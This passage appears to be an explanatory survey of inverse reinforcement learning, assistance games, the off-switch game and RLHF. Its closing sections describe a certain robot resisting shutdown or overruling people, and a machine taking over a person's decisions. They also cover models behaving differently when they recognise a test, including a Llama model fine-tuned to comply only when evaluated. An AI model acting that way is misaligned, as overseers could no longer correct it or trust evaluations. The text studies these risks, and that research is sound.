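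Each of these pairs can be written as a program for π plus a few extra lines. No pair can be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward produces π.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than a useless one. It must specify how strong each of the person's biases is, and the policy alone does not determine which choices were mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but they present this as a conjecture. If a realistic explanation needs 20 more bits than a useless one, its prior probability is about a million times lower. More data will not change this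 ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

A simplicity prior also fails to exclude the opposite of the true reward. Reversing the sign of the reward in a realistic planner-reward pair, and having the planner reverse it back before planning, leaves the behaviour unchanged. An expert who dislikes mud and plans well therefore behaves the same as one who likes mud but plans to minimise its reward. The reversed pair's program is longer by only about two minus signs, and even that difference depends on the programming language. An apprentice that planned well for the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that taking the program's running time into account does not solve the problem either.

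### Assumptions that could separate them

The theorems apply to a learner that assumes nothing about planning. A Boltzmann learner with a known β assumes a particular planner, so it excludes all three planners in the table and the reversed one. A learner that assumes a perfect expert instead cannot rule out the second reward in the table, because π is also the best long-term policy for that reward. That reward is the average reward that Lazzati and Metelli derived for an optimal expert.

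Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are judgements about what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which rewards are plausible. A learner cannot derive them from behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. A designer could try to give them to a machine, but nobody has a complete list.

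Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting very confidently. She may bet because she wants to win money and her cards suggest she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and bet because his manner suggests he has the better hand. The two motives correspond to opposite rewards. An observer could tell them apart by knowing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the observer could tell what the steps in her reasoning represent.

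The simplest way to find out what someone wants is to ask them. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorems apply to it, and they allow for a person who always says the opposite of what they want. The learner therefore has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Few would object to that assumption, which suggests that modest assumptions could rule out the most absurd explanations of behaviour, though they would not be enough to measure every bias.

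A learner can also study how a person plans in tasks with a known goal and apply the result to other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this idea in 2019. An early version, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first attempt, starts with a nearly Boltzmann-rational planner and adapts it to fit the person's systematic errors.

The hyperbolic expert usually takes 6 points now instead of waiting for 10. If the delayed reward is known to be 10 points, the learner can infer that the expert values it at only 5, and can correct for this when inferring the unknown size of another reward with the same delay. This requires the bias to be the same in both tasks. It also requires that the expert wanted the points in the first task, which the learner again has to assume.

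### A person who teaches

Some of these assumptions will be wrong, so it matters whether the machine's uncertainty makes it cautious. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as two players who receive the same reward, which only the person knows. This setup is now also called an assistance game. The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to fetch them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

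The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items of any kind. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. If the person ignores the robot, they make two staples, and the robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

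A good teacher may violate the assumption, common to most IRL methods, that the expert acts as if nobody were watching. In a simulated navigation task with 500 different rewards, instructive demonstrations still led to lower regret than expert ones, although the learner interpreted both as ordinary expert behaviour. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews similar evidence that demonstrations lead to better reward estimates when the person means to teach than when they just do the task. The posterior may still be wrong, so a PAC certificate based on it would not be valid when the demonstrator is teaching.

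Assistance games are hard to solve exactly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and removed the requirement that the person be rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that an ideal teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns. For a complicated task, people may find it easier just to demonstrate.

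### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same approach to whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

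A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. By waiting, the robot keeps the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose an action is worth 10 points if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the robot gives it a 10% chance of being bad. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 9 points if the person never makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 9 − 11q, so it is better than acting immediately only when q is below about 18%. The table shows how the result depends on the robot's uncertainty.

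| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Advantage of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 18% |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 points | 0% |

A robot that is certain it is right will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. This can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong will also refuse to defer to anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

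This is awkward for active IRL, which aims to reduce uncertainty. The better the queries work, the less reason the apprentice has to accept correction. That would be harmless if its model were right, since little would be left to correct. But the learner in the hyperbolic example had the wrong model and became almost certain of the wrong answer. If the person then tried to stop it from taking the 6 points, it would treat the attempt as a mistake.

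A posterior that is too narrow, such as AVRIL's, would also make a machine too ready to overrule people. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. More uncertainty than the evidence warranted made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

In the basic game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more worrying possibility, in which a machine that concludes a person acts irrationally can increase its expected reward by taking over the person's decisions or even changing the person's behaviour.

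*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the person communicates preferences and the robot estimates their utilities with a machine learning model. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, as the table above shows, because an uncertain robot will still act if the person makes too many mistakes. The paper leaves open what happens over repeated interactions, where the robot's uncertainty would normally shrink.

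### Reward models trained on human comparisons

The most widely used form of reward inference today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of a language model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to score outputs in a way that predicts these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Spizzirri calls RLHF the industry standard and says the industry has largely moved past IRL and assistance games.

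Comparisons avoid some of the difficulties of IRL because the person judges a finished output, so the learner does not have to work out how the person would plan a long series of actions. The learner still needs a model of how people choose, usually the formula for a Boltzmann-rational expert with two options. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems therefore also apply to comparisons, with the rater's way of judging in place of the planner.

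Pooling the answers of many raters can also hide disagreement between them. If 60% of raters firmly prefer the first output and 40% firmly prefer the second, a model with β = 1 gives the first a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if every rater slightly preferred the first output and chose it 60% of the time. The language model therefore learns to favour the first output in both cases, even though this satisfies everyone when the slight preference is shared but overrides a firm minority when raters are split.

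A standard reward model also gives a single score, with no measure of the uncertainty that makes the robot in the off-switch game accept correction. A Bayesian posterior over rewards would supply that uncertainty, and this may be the most useful thing Bayesian IRL can offer systems trained on comparisons.

### Inferring the goals of language models

IRL can also treat the AI system as the expert and infer what goals it has acquired. *The Alignment Auditor* does this for language models, using Bayesian inference. This could let developers find a bad goal before it causes harm, but only if the model's behaviour in tests reveals how it will behave elsewhere.

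*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that predicting what a system will do from its past behaviour can fail even when the observer knows the system's objective. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its usual patients. The developers then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

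Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs the AI could hold that both fit everything it has seen. Under the first, the treatments have expected values of 0.2 and 0.8 for the new patients, so the AI would choose the second treatment. Under the second, the values are 0.8 and 0.4, so it would choose the first. An observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which beliefs it holds. In other cases, an observer can rule out some decisions, especially when the new conditions were common in the original data.

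The problem is worse if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two hypotheses about a system's goals that predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can distinguish them, and more tests of the same kind don't help. This follows almost directly from the definitions and holds even for a system that cannot recognise tests. Test awareness makes it a practical concern because it gives the system a way to behave differently outside tests.

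In an illustrative gridworld, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails are always present in tests but only half the time in actual use. One possible agent crosses safely whenever it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. An IRL learner that observed only the tests would infer that the agent avoids danger.

Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper limit on how much such an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. The total variation distance between its action probabilities in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that its observations give about which setting it is in. With the guardrails, if tests and real use are equally likely, I is 0.22 and the limit is 0.66. The actual distance is 0.5, because the agent takes the shortcut half the time in real use and never in tests. If developers made the tests realistic enough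 to reduce I to 0.005, the limit would fall to 0.1.

To show that a real language model can behave like this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model released by Meta. The model complied perfectly when told explicitly that it was being evaluated, but not always when the prompt only implied this. Because it was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often such behaviour arises by itself.

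IRL assumes that the expert acts on the same reward whether or not the learner is watching. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test violates this assumption. Active queries may make the problem worse, because the most informative situations are often unusual, and a model may find these easier to recognise as tests. Santos-Grueiro concludes that developers need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. They would then have to work out what the model's internal steps represent.
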